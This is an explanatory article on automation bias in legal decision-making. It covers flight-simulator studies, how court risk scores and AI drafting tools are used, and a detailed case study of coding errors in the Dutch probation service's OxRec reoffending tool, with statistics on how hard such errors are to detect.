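# Automation bias and the difficulty of detecting small errors in large AI systems used for legal decisions

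## What is automation bias, and where does AI enter legal decisions?

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than it deserves, and to discount or not look for information that contradicts it. Psychologists who studied airline cockpits developed the idea in the 1990s. It matters in law because courts, probation services and benefits agencies now use software to estimate risk, work out entitlements and draft text, and they usually count on a person to catch the software's mistakes. This safeguard is weaker than it appears if that person relies too heavily on the output.

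Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistakes. An error of commission means following wrong automated advice. For example, a judge might detain a defendant because of a "high risk" label, although the case file shows that the label is based on someone else's conviction. An error of omission means missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. For example, a law clerk might run a draft ruling through citation-checking software, see no warning, and leave in a misquotation that a glance at the original case would have exposed.

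In both examples, evidence that could have corrected the error was available. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat this as part of the concept, so someone who follows a bad output when no contrary evidence is available has made a mistake but has not shown bias. They would also exclude some errors that stem from an unreasonable workload, which matters for a caseworker with hundreds of files and only minutes for each. They call the bias "weak" when people never consult the contrary evidence and "strong" when people know of it but follow the output anyway. The two forms probably need different remedies. Making the case file easier to open may help a clerk who would otherwise not have looked at it, but it does little for a clerk who read the file and still believed the score.

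### The cockpit experiments

An early and much-cited result comes from a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had twelve airline crews fly a series of short trips with one of three checklists: a paper one, an electronic one that required the crew to acknowledge each item by hand, or an electronic one that sensed completed items by itself. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, then looked at how the crews handled an engine emergency. Of the crews with the self-sensing checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper. Each group had only four crews, so the difference is three crews against one and could easily have arisen by chance.

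Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran a larger and cleaner test with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published in 1999. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an on-screen aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers programmed it to stay silent at six events and to display a wrong instruction at six others. They warned the students that the aid could fail, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

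Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Although the aided students had accurate instruments in front of them the whole time, they also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the aided students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100, compared with 84 for the unaided students. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events, so its users were about as accurate as the aid. They did better than the unaided students when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong. A court using such a tool could likewise make better decisions on average but be less likely to catch the tool's mistakes.

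These were undergraduates earning course credit, but trained pilots were no more careful in a separate simulation that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes. Virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

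The more serious limit on applying these results to law is that the students could check the aid against an infallible gauge on the same screen. A judge with a risk score can also consult the case file, hear the opposing lawyers and observe the defendant, but none of these can establish what the defendant will do next year.

### Why people over-rely

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that checking an answer takes more attention than accepting it, so people use the system's output as a shortcut. Skitka and her co-workers favoured this account. Others emphasise trust, arguing that when a system has been right many times, or has a reputation for being right, people trust it more than its actual reliability warrants.

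The evidence on whether excessive trust causes automation bias is mixed. Skitka's students underrated their aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They still followed its wrong instructions, which a theory based on excessive trust does not easily explain. But students who believed more strongly that the aid made them more accurate also tended to make more errors of commission (a correlation of 0.59). Trust seems to play some part, though people may stop checking a machine without thinking it is especially reliable.

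Divided attention is another proposed cause. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, found automation bias in single tasks too, such as looking for cancer on a scan, so a judge reading quietly in chambers may also be at risk. The bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis. By that reasoning, a screen that displays "detain" is riskier than one that lists the defendant's missed court dates.

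Finally, sharing a task can spread responsibility for it. People put in less effort when they share a task with a group, and Skitka's team argued that sharing one with a computer can have the same effect. The students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of commission, with a correlation of 0.66. They reported this feeling after the trials, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight. Still, the same could happen in court, where a judge may assume that the developers tested the score and the developers may assume that the judge will question it.

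### Ignoring good advice, and anchoring

People also make the opposite mistake of discounting or avoiding automated advice, typically after seeing it fail, even when it outperforms human judgement. Researchers call this habit algorithm aversion. In law, it shows up as a bad override, a decision that departs from a correct automated recommendation.

Because both mistakes exist, counts of how often officials follow or override the software are hard to interpret. An agreement rate is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the automated output. A rate of 95% may mean that officials approve the output without checking it, or that they and the software independently reach the same obvious answers. Frequent overrides may reflect careful review or stubbornness. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing whether the person or the software was right when they disagreed.

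Anchoring is a separate effect, in which a first number or opinion pulls a later judgement towards it, whether it came from a person or a machine. A prosecutor's demand for eight years can raise the sentence even if the judge thinks the demand is absurd. In automation bias, people give an output extra weight, or skip checking it, because it comes from an automated system. A risk score that a judge sees before reading the file could have both effects. An experimenter could separate them by giving judges the same number and telling some that it came from a colleague and others that it came from a computer.

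### How a risk score works

Automated output enters legal decisions in three main forms: risk scores, automated calculations or eligibility findings, and text drafted by a language model. Risk scores have the longest research record. A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court, often reported as low, medium or high. In the United States, judges see these scores when they decide on pretrial release or a sentence, and parole boards see them when they decide whether to release someone from prison. Typically, a court or probation officer has already filled in the answers used to calculate the score, based on records and sometimes an interview.

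The arithmetic is usually simple. Developers begin with records of past defendants whose outcomes they know. They estimate how strongly each recorded fact, such as age or a pending charge, was associated with the outcome, and turn that estimate into a weight. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely discussed American pretrial tool, uses nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*, its developers appear to have used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome, and then rounded the results to whole numbers so that staff could add them up easily.

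In an invented example, a past missed court date adds two points, a pending charge adds one, and being under 23 adds two. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and no missed dates scores three. The developers find that 30% of earlier defendants with three points failed to appear. They have set "medium" to start at 25% and "high" at 35%, so the judge sees the word "medium".

That last step discards information. A defendant at 36% gets the same label as one at 80%, but a different label from one at 34%. Setting the cut-off also requires a value judgment that data cannot settle, because a lower cut-off catches more people who will get into trouble but also flags more who would not. Someone made that trade-off before the judge opened the file, and the judge cannot infer it from the label alone.

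People often call these tools AI, but most of those in use apply older statistical methods. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world system built on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Simpler tools can still contain errors. A wrong weight changes every score that depends on it, and errors in OxRec, a Dutch tool for predicting reoffending, went uncorrected for seven years.

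Even a correctly built score is a rough guide. Researchers often measure a tool's accuracy by how often it gives a person who reoffended a higher score than a person who did not. Random guessing would get 50%, and a 2021 review of six American pretrial tools found results between 64% and 73%. This measures only ranking, and a tool can rank people well while overstating everyone's risk. Very few published studies report calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. In a well-calibrated tool, about 20 in 100 people scored at 20% go on to reoffend.

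The judge has information that the tool lacks, such as signs of remorse, but can also be swayed by things that don't affect the tool, such as fatigue. So a disagreement between the two does not by itself show which is wrong.

### Calculations and drafted text

An automated calculation or eligibility finding applies rules to the facts of a case. Software can work out a benefit, a child support payment or a prisoner's release date, or determine whether a person qualifies. A caseworker or records officer normally sees the result first and issues the decision in the agency's name. The person affected gets a letter, and a judge sees the result only if someone appeals. Much of this software follows fixed rules and is not AI in the modern sense, but the official, like a user of AI, receives a finished answer and can choose whether to check it. Unlike a risk score, a calculation normally has a right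 answer under the law, which a reviewer could find by redoing the calculation.

Courts use large language models, AI systems that produce text, for research, summaries and drafting. A judge or law clerk is usually the first to read the text and edits it. The judge decides the case and signs the ruling, and the parties see only the finished document, often unable to tell which sentences a machine wrote. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (March 2026) reported that federal judges were trying such tools for jury instructions, procedural histories and hearing questions. One magistrate judge in Florida had used one during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. The characteristic danger is the fabricated citation, a reference to a case, quotation or record that does not exist. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey have already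 had to withdraw rulings that contained invented material.

The US National Center for State Courts has sorted uses of AI in courts by risk. According to the think tank R Street, the scheme rates drafting opinions as moderate risk, which calls for active checking of accuracy, and pretrial risk assessment as high risk, which calls for human review and a human final decision. It rates automated decisions about incarceration as unacceptable. R Street considers such frameworks useful against automation bias. That is too generous if the framework includes no other safeguards, because the moderate- and high-risk uses both rely on a human reviewer, whose attention automation bias weakens.

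### How much courts use AI

The best recent figures on judges come from *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US federal judges in December 2025. It was sent to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 judges, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30% for the judges themselves and about 40% for others in their chambers. Fewer than one in four judges answered, and those with strong views on AI may have been more or less willing to reply, so the true rates could be noticeably different.

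About 24% of the judges surveyed had no official policy on AI in chambers, and 20% formally prohibited it. About 45% said court administrators had not provided any training.

State courts, which handle most American cases, reported lower use of AI. In a survey of 443 state and local judges and court staff, 17% said their court was using generative AI, according to LawNext's *U.S. State Courts Cautiously Approach AI Despite Efficiency Promises and Staffing Crises* (2025). This figure isn't directly comparable to the federal one, which measured use by individual judges. It is also probably out of date. The follow-up survey, Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), describes state courts as having moved from deciding whether to adopt AI to the harder work of implementing it. Half of the court professionals in that survey reported rising caseloads, according to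 the National Center for State Courts' *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment*. Heavy caseloads make AI attractive to courts but leave staff less time to check its output.

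## How did a Dutch reoffending score stay wrong for seven years?

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime. The three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service started using it in 2018 and paused it on 12 February 2026. The same day, the Justice and Security Inspectorate, a government watchdog, published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report on errors that had been in the probation service's software since the launch.

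Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors and judges on a person's circumstances, the risk of reoffending and the conditions that might reduce that risk, such as treatment or a ban from certain places. OxRec was a compulsory part of that work, and officers ran it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Their written reports to prosecutors and judges gave its result as a percentage and as a label of low, medium or high. The Inspectorate found 97 published rulings that cited an OxRec estimate, but Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings.

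The tool is tiny by the standards of modern AI, and *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) examines the open question of whether it counts as AI at all under EU law. The case is instructive because the tool is so small. Anyone with the code and the published formula could have checked the arithmetic on a pocket calculator, but apparently nobody did so for seven years.

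### How the calculation works

An officer enters thirteen facts, including age, sex, income, time in detention and drug use. Each answer raises or lowers a running total by its weight, and a formula turns the total into a percentage. For general reoffending, which means any new offence, a risk below 30% counts as low and one above 50% as high. The cut-offs for violent reoffending are 10% and 30%.

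Researchers at the University of Oxford derived the weights from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. Before adopting the tool, the probation service asked them to test it on Dutch data. *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation* (Fazel, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) reports the results for 9,072 people released from prison and 6,329 people on probation who had not been in prison. The original version predicted far too much reoffending. Within two years, 59% of the Swedish prisoners had reoffended, but only 44% of the Dutch prisoners and 28% of the Dutch non-prisoners had. The researchers therefore lowered the predictions and published separate formulas for former prisoners and everyone else.

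Both formulas have the same form:

risk = 1 − S^exp(k × total)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the total is the sum of the weights plus a small fixed adjustment. S is the predicted share of people with a total of zero who go two years without reoffending. For general reoffending, S is 0.4450 and k is 0.8604 for former prisoners, and S is 0.5612 and k is 0.7741 for people who were not detained. A total of zero therefore means a risk of 55.5% for a former prisoner and 43.9% for someone who was not detained.

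### Three faults in the code

The probation service's software swapped the two formulas. It applied the formula for former prisoners to people who had not been detained, which overstated their risk, and the formula for non-prisoners to people who had been detained, which understated theirs.

The software also classed anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. On its own, this second fault would have applied the non-prisoner formula to those people and given them lower scores. But because the formulas were reversed, the two mistakes cancelled out, and the software applied the correct formula for former prisoners.

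| Person | Class in the software | Formula the software used | Correct formula | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not detained | Not detained | Former prisoner | Non-prisoner | Too high |
| Detained under six months | Not detained | Former prisoner | Former prisoner | None |
| Detained six months or more | Detained | Non-prisoner | Former prisoner | Too low |

In the Dutch sample that Fazel and colleagues used, 76% of the prisoners had served less than six months, so this accident probably gave most former prisoners the right formula. Correcting only the swap would have moved all of those people to the wrong one. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's letter to parliament about the findings, confirms that the service repaired the swap in autumn 2025. It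 does not state whether the service changed the six-month rule at the same time.

The third fault was a wrong number for drug problems. In the published model, a drug problem adds 0.571 to the total for general reoffending. The software added only 0.512, so everyone with a drug problem got a slightly lower total than they should have.

All three errors were systematic, meaning they affected every case of a certain kind in the same way. An officer who compared two drug users' scores would have seen nothing odd, because both were too low for the same reason.

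### What the wrong numbers did to one person's score

An appendix to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* contains an invented example of the output officers saw. It puts the person's risk of general reoffending at 25% within one year and 36% within two, with the label "medium". Suppose that this person is a former prisoner with a drug problem, that 36% is the correct figure, and that the drug weight is the only fault.

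The software's total is then too small by 0.059, the difference between 0.571 and 0.512. Multiplying this difference by k gives about 0.051, so the formula raises S to a power about 5% smaller than it should. The risk comes out at 34.6% instead of 36%. The label is still "medium", and no officer could tell from an interview and a case file that the risk should have been 1.4 percentage points higher.

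The same small error matters more for someone near a cut-off. A drug user whose correct score was 51% would have scored 49%, and the label would have changed from high to medium.

Swapping the formulas for former prisoners and non-prisoners did more damage. A former prisoner who had served a year and whose total came to zero should have scored 55.5%, which is high, but the non-prisoners' formula gave 43.9%, which is medium. If that person also had a drug problem, the wrong weight lowered the score to 42.4%. Someone with a total of zero who had never been detained had the opposite error, scoring 55.5% instead of 43.9%.

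### Faults of method

Besides the code, the Inspectorate criticised the service for still using weights derived from Swedish prisoners of 2001 to 2009 on Dutch people in 2025, including suspects whom no court had convicted. Seena Fazel, the Oxford psychiatrist who led the tool's development, replied that it was wrong to say the tool relied on old Swedish data, because the team had revised it for the Dutch population and published the results (NL Times, *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026).

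Each side is right about a different part of the formula. The Dutch test changed S, which sets the general level of risk, and k, which sets how strongly the total affects it. It kept the relative weights, so drug use still counted as much compared with age or income as it had in Sweden. Fazel and colleagues judged new weights unnecessary because the adjusted predictions matched the overall Dutch reoffending rates well. They also warned that adjusting the level would not be enough in a country where the individual factors had very different effects.

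The adjusted tool ranked people less accurately than the original. The original gave a violent reoffender a higher score than a non-reoffender about 75% of the time in Sweden, and the adjusted tool did so about 68% of the time in the Netherlands. One possible reason is that the definitions of eleven of the thirteen inputs had changed. For example, the Swedish model counted people as employed if they did at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also counted volunteers and people looking after their children, so the weight estimated for the Swedish group may not suit the Dutch one.

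Two inputs of the original model were missing. One was severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch research data did not record it, so the researchers set it to "absent" for everyone, and the probation software did the same. This has little effect on predictions of how many people in a large group will reoffend, but the score of a person with psychosis leaves out something that the original model treated as raising the risk, and officers had no way to enter it. Fazel argued that the effect was minimal because no more than 3% of comparable groups have such a condition. That is a fair point about the average across everyone, but 3% of 43,500 uses a year is about 1,300, all with an error in the same direction.

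The other missing input was migration background. The service left it out because using it would have been direct discrimination under the Dutch constitution. Instead, the service gave everyone 30.75% of the input's weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants. The original model gave migrants the full weight and everyone else none, so every score differed at least slightly from what that model would have produced.

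That detail helps explain the Inspectorate's most quoted finding, that OxRec had never made a correct prediction in Dutch use. The finding is accurate if "correct" means matching the intended calculation with all its original inputs. But for a person detained for three months, without a drug problem or a severe mental illness, the remaining difference came from a substitution the service had a good legal reason to make.

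### How large were the errors overall?

To measure the combined effect, the Inspectorate listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each one, it calculated the risk twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation software did.

| | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with too low a score | 75% | 58% |
| Average error when too low | 4.9 points | 1 point |
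| Average error when too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Largest errors | Over 15 points | About 5 points |
| Right risk category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Swapping the two formulas caused smaller errors for violent reoffending, mainly because the formulas differ less for that prediction. But all 97 of the published rulings cited the score for general reoffending, where about 21% of the categories were wrong.

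That 21% is a share of the combinations of traits in the simulation, so the true share of people with a wrong label could be higher or lower. The simulation counts a married woman with a high income, a drug problem and two years in prison the same as a single young man with a low income and a short sentence, although officers see far more people like him.

For the same reason, the Inspectorate's conclusion that OxRec mostly underestimated risk may describe the list of combinations better than it describes actual defendants. The swap made risk too low for people detained for six months or more and too high for people who had not been detained. Three of the tool's categories for time in detention cover six months or more, so well over half of the combinations must describe the first group. In the Dutch sample from 2011 and 2012, however, that group made up only about 13%, while people who had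 not been detained made up 41%. If the service's recent caseload resembles that sample, the swap raised more people's scores than it lowered.

The simulation is also limited because it compares the software's scores with those of the intended version of OxRec, not with whether people reoffended. Since the intended version was itself only a rough guide, some of the "wrong" scores will by chance have been closer to the truth.

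In its press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the Inspectorate wrote that the tool had misjudged the risk in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". This overstates the result by rounding 21% up to a quarter and by treating combinations of answers as real recommendations. When a member of parliament asked about the quarter, state secretary Claudia van Bruggen replied with the figures of 21% and 6%, but still described them as shares of cases (Van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*).

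Fazel thought the Inspectorate had exaggerated. The developers simulated 100,000 people and, as Fazel told NL Times, found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1%. A simulation of plausible people is in principle a better guide than a list of every combination. But Fazel did not say in the short statement whether the figure covered general or violent reoffending, or whether scores that were too high had cancelled out scores that were too low. For violent reoffending, the Inspectorate's own averages were also about one point. Even a correct average of 1% would not show how many people ended up on the wrong side of a cut-off.

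### What the officers saw

The service always maintained that OxRec only supported its officers. Officers first gathered information on nine areas of a person's life, such as housing, work, addiction and attitude, and they could depart from the score if they gave reasons. According to the justice ministry's letter, the service regarded the tool as a "mirror" for officers to check their own assessment.

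There was a sensible argument for giving probation officers a tool to check their judgement against. Officers often never learn whether the people they assessed went on to reoffend, so they get little chance to correct their habits. The service also pointed to research in which a structured tool combined with professional judgement did better than judgement alone. But the same lack of feedback meant that officers could not learn from experience that the tool was inaccurate.

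The procedure and training made OxRec's score more persuasive than the service intended. Officers filled in OxRec as the last step before their final judgement. The software displayed the score, copied it into the report, and immediately prompted them for that judgement. The Inspectorate saw a risk that this order would anchor officers to the score. It also saw a risk of automation bias in the training. Staff heard in a podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin, and that they should not simply disregard OxRec.

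The coin comparison would have been misleading even if the tool had worked correctly. On the scale where a coin toss gets 50%, the Dutch version of OxRec got about 68%, which the Inspectorate classes as "limited". The podcast also suggested that when OxRec gave a low risk and the officer thought it was medium, the officer could check whether the score was only one or two points short of medium and adjust the professional judgement accordingly. The wrong drug weight alone produced an error of about that size, and the average error in the simulation was more than twice as large, so officers were learning to read meaning into differences that the faults could easily have created.

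In 2023 and 2024 the officers' final judgement matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases, which does not by itself show that they were deferring to it. The software recorded the officers' opinions only after displaying the score, so the Inspectorate could not establish what they would have decided without OxRec. If the software had also recorded their opinions beforehand, the service could have counted how often they changed their minds.

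Other evidence suggests that the score did influence judgements. In a 2021 study cited by the Inspectorate, Van den Berg and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history were the two strongest influences on the final judgement, and that the score was the strongest for violent reoffending. They nevertheless concluded that it was not decisive. The Inspectorate interviewed five officers, who said they gave the tool as much weight as their own assessment, had to think and justify less because of it, and could let it decide the matter when they were in doubt. Some added that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score. Five interviews are too few to show how common either attitude was.

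More scepticism would not have been enough to find the faults. Officers departed from OxRec in 22% of cases, or roughly 9,600 times a year, and the errors still went unnoticed. The software did not show them the weights, so they could not see which answers had raised or lowered a score. Jovchevski and colleagues reserve "automation bias" for people who had contrary evidence available, so by their definition an officer who accepted 34.6% in place of 36% was mistaken but not biased. An officer could have evidence against an individual score, such as knowing that someone had psychosis, but evidence of a swapped formula existed only in the code.

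### Why outside scrutiny missed the code

OxRec was more open to inspection than most risk tools. Its developers had published the formulas and weights, it had passed a large test on Dutch data, and a law professor had criticised it in a leading Dutch legal journal. None of these apparent checks involved the program that officers were using.

Publishing the formulas made it possible to find the errors, but only for someone who also had the code or a set of real cases with their scores. Outside researchers had neither, and officers had the cases and scores but did not see the weights. Programmers had to take some care to copy the model correctly, because the weights were in a 2016 paper and the Dutch formulas were in the 2019 one, with notes on which inputs to drop from which formula. Nobody has established whether the errors arose in copying.

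The validation tested the OxRec formula, not the software that the probation service later used. Fazel and colleagues applied the model to records from 2011 and 2012, years before the service had any OxRec software, and did the calculations in their own statistics program. They could show that the formula worked adequately in the Netherlands, but not that it would later be coded correctly. In 2026, Fazel told NL Times that the faults came from the local software and that the original developers had not been involved in it. This is a fair answer to the three coding faults, but it is less convincing for the missing mental-illness input, which the developers' own Dutch study had also set to "absent".

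A later test on live scores might have exposed the swap. According to the 2019 paper, a study following new cases was under way in the Netherlands, but the Inspectorate found that the service had not regularly revalidated the tool after its launch and had no plans to do so. Such a test needs many cases to reveal a small error, but OxRec produced tens of thousands of scores a year and was off by ten points or more for whole groups.

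In a 2020 academic article, Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity and lead to ethnic profiling. The service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister said that the neighbourhood score measured social and economic status. Neither explained why the neighbourhood score could not also stand in for ethnicity. The service also argued that this input changed reoffending scores by only 0 to 2 points on average. In the five years after the article, it took no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination. The debate was about which facts the tool should use, and everyone in it seems to have assumed that the software calculated scores correctly. If the service had tested the tool with and without the disputed inputs, somebody would have had to examine the calculation and might have noticed that the formulas were in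 the wrong places.

No single person or committee in the service was responsible for the algorithms. Knowledge of them was scattered across the three organisations, staff gave advice on maintenance case by case, and the service had too few software tests to catch a wrong formula. The Inspectorate found the faults by reading the program code, the design documents and the record of every change to the software.

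It checked three other tools in the same way, all used by the service for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, and found no coding faults in their individual scores. Those tools add up whole points and show officers the points for each question, so a wrong value would be easier to spot. Officers agreed with them in 82% of cases, only slightly more often than with the faulty OxRec.

### The pause and the unknown effect on sentences

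The Inspectorate warned the heads of the three organisations in July 2025. The organisations began repairs but kept using OxRec until the following February. At the usual rate, that means about 25,000 more uses, some of them after the swap was fixed. Van Bruggen defended the delay by arguing that a responsible pause required new working arrangements for many staff. This argument has some merit, since officers had relied on the tool for every piece of advice. But the service could have told officers and courts about the swap at once, even if it needed months to replace the tool.

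During the pause, officers assess risk without OxRec, and a colleague may review the result. The service intends to bring the tool back after checking all of its software and making the necessary improvements. The ministry promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026.

It is not known how far the errors changed anyone's punishment. In an internal briefing, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), civil servants at the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid acknowledged that probation advice influences whether a suspect is held before trial and which sentence a court imposes. But the Inspectorate did not study whether wrong scores had led to different advice, or how prosecutors and judges had used that advice. *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026) records that Van Bruggen answered no when asked in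 parliament whether there were any known cases of people punished too heavily because of an algorithm's estimate. This answer offers little reassurance because nobody has looked for such cases.

The ministry argued that it is impossible to check past cases, because every piece of advice rested on a human judgement that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. That is probably true of the judgements, but the scores could probably be recalculated. The Inspectorate noted that the service could have retrained OxRec on the data it had collected since 2018, so the answers that officers entered should still exist. Running them through a corrected version would identify the people who went to court with the wrong label, though not what an officer would otherwise have advised.

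## Why are small errors in a large system hard to detect?

In the Inspectorate's simulation, OxRec's faults moved a typical score for general reoffending by about five percentage points. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* gives the example of a person who should have scored 39% but scored 34%. Both scores count as medium risk, and either would seem reasonable to an officer who had just interviewed the person.

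If this person then commits another crime, the score of 34% could still have been correct, because about a third of people with a correct score of 34% reoffend. The crime favours 39% over 34% only in the ratio of 39 to 34, so an officer who had thought the two scores equally likely should now favour 39% by 53 to 47. If the person does not reoffend, the evidence for 34% is about as weak. A single case can refute a prediction of 0% or 100%, but risk scores are rarely that extreme.

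Redoing a calculation under fixed rules can expose a mistake, but a release date that is wrong by a month still looks like an ordinary date, so its appearance gives no one a reason to check it. Software can reject a risk of 140% or a release on 31 February because those values are impossible, but the same check would miss an incorrect risk of 34%.

Labels make a wrong output even harder to recognise. On Static-99R, one of the Dutch probation service's tools for sexual offences, "high" starts at a risk of 19.6%, while on OxRec's scale for general reoffending it starts at 50%. Officers who use Static-99R see only the word, so they may think a correct label is too severe or fail to notice a wrong one.

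### How many cases would a reviewer need?

A reviewer can recognise some errors on sight, such as a conviction in the file that belongs to someone else. If such errors occur at random in a share p of all cases, the chance that n cases include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing one, a reviewer has to read about 3/p cases, or about twice as many if they recognise only half the errors.

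| Error rate | Cases needed if the reviewer recognises every error | Cases needed if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | About 600 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 6,000 |

A judge who handled ten scored cases a week, 50 weeks a year, would need 30 weeks to reach 300 cases and six years to reach 3,000. Even then, a single error would probably look like a one-off slip. Two errors are the fewest that might suggest a pattern. At an error rate of 0.1%, a perfect reviewer would need to check about 4,700 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least two.

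Other errors show up only when someone compares predictions with what people went on to do. Suppose the tool predicts 34% for a group whose true rate is 39%. A standard statistical test with an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, needs this many followed-up cases:

n = [1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66) + 0.84 × √(0.39 × 0.61)]² / 0.05² ≈ 720

1.96 and 0.84 are the usual multipliers for those two chances. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases. Detecting OxRec's wrong drug weight this way, which could turn 36% into 34.6%, would take about 9,100 cases. The swapped formulas, which could turn 55.5% into 43.9%, would take about 145.

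A probation officer who assessed 100 people a year with scores around 34% would expect 34 of them to reoffend if the scores were right and 39 if the true rate were five points higher. But chance alone could produce any number from 25 to 43, so five extra reoffenders would be weak evidence that the scores were wrong. Collecting 720 cases would take the officer more than seven years, plus two more for the last outcomes to come in, and probation officers often never learn the outcomes.

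The Dutch service as a whole ran OxRec about 43,500 times a year, so it reached 720 uses about every six days. An agency of that size can detect a five-point error that no single officer could see, if it checks who reoffended and compares the results with the scores.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Checking predictions against outcomes takes time. OxRec's main prediction covers two years, so a service that introduced a faulty version today would have to wait two years for the first complete results. At the Dutch rate of use, the faulty version would produce about 87,000 scores in the meantime. A service can find errors sooner in a tool that predicts missed court dates, because most of those dates fall within months.

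Some outcomes can never be observed. A defendant in jail cannot skip a hearing, so nobody learns whether that person would have turned up if released. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A "label" is the recorded outcome that a tool learns from or is tested against, and the labels are selective because judges' decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

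A court that learns of its tool's errors only from what goes wrong after release will tend to notice scores that were too low and miss scores that were too high. If a score is too low and the judge releases the defendant, a new arrest may at least prompt questions. If a score is too high and the judge detains the defendant, the court cannot observe what the defendant would have done if released.

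Missing outcomes can make court records misleading. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020. About 3.8% of all defendants failed to appear, but only 0.01% of those denied bail did, typically because they had escaped or died. These rates make the detained defendants look the most reliable, but the records don't show whether they would have appeared if released.

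The researchers trained three kinds of prediction model on these records and handled the missing outcomes in five ways. One method assumed that everyone in detention would have appeared if released, and another assumed that nobody would have. Two methods left the detained people out, and one of these gave extra weight to released defendants whose recorded traits made detention likely. The last filled in each missing outcome from the most similar released defendants. Nobody can verify these assumptions from the records, yet the choice between them changed the predictions, sometimes by more than the choice of model did. All the models were weak, scoring about 10 or 11 for released defendants on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect. A stronger model might depend less on how its developers handle the missing outcomes.

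A randomised trial can partly overcome the problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge Public Safety Assessment scores at a random selection of bail hearings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a trial can reveal the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without the score, even though neither error rate is known.

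For example, suppose chance decides which of 2,000 hearings get a score, with 1,000 in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people, and 140 of them get into trouble. With it, the judge releases 650, and 110 get into trouble. Because the groups were assigned by chance, about the same number of people in each would have got into trouble if everyone had been released. With the score, the judge must therefore have detained about 30 more of those people. The judge detained 50 more people in total, so about 20 of them would have behaved well. The score prevented about 30 mistaken releases and caused about 20 needless detentions, a net reduction of about 10 mistakes. This calculation doesn't require knowing how each detained person would have behaved.

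A trial like this measures how the score affects decisions, not whether the score is correct. If a tool overstated everyone's risk by five points and the judge ignored the tool, the trial would find no difference.

### Random and systematic errors

A clerk who types a birth year as 1978 instead of 1987 makes a random error. It conflicts with the rest of that person's file, so a careful reader could catch it, but only by opening that file. Across thousands of cases, such errors go in both directions and barely change the average.

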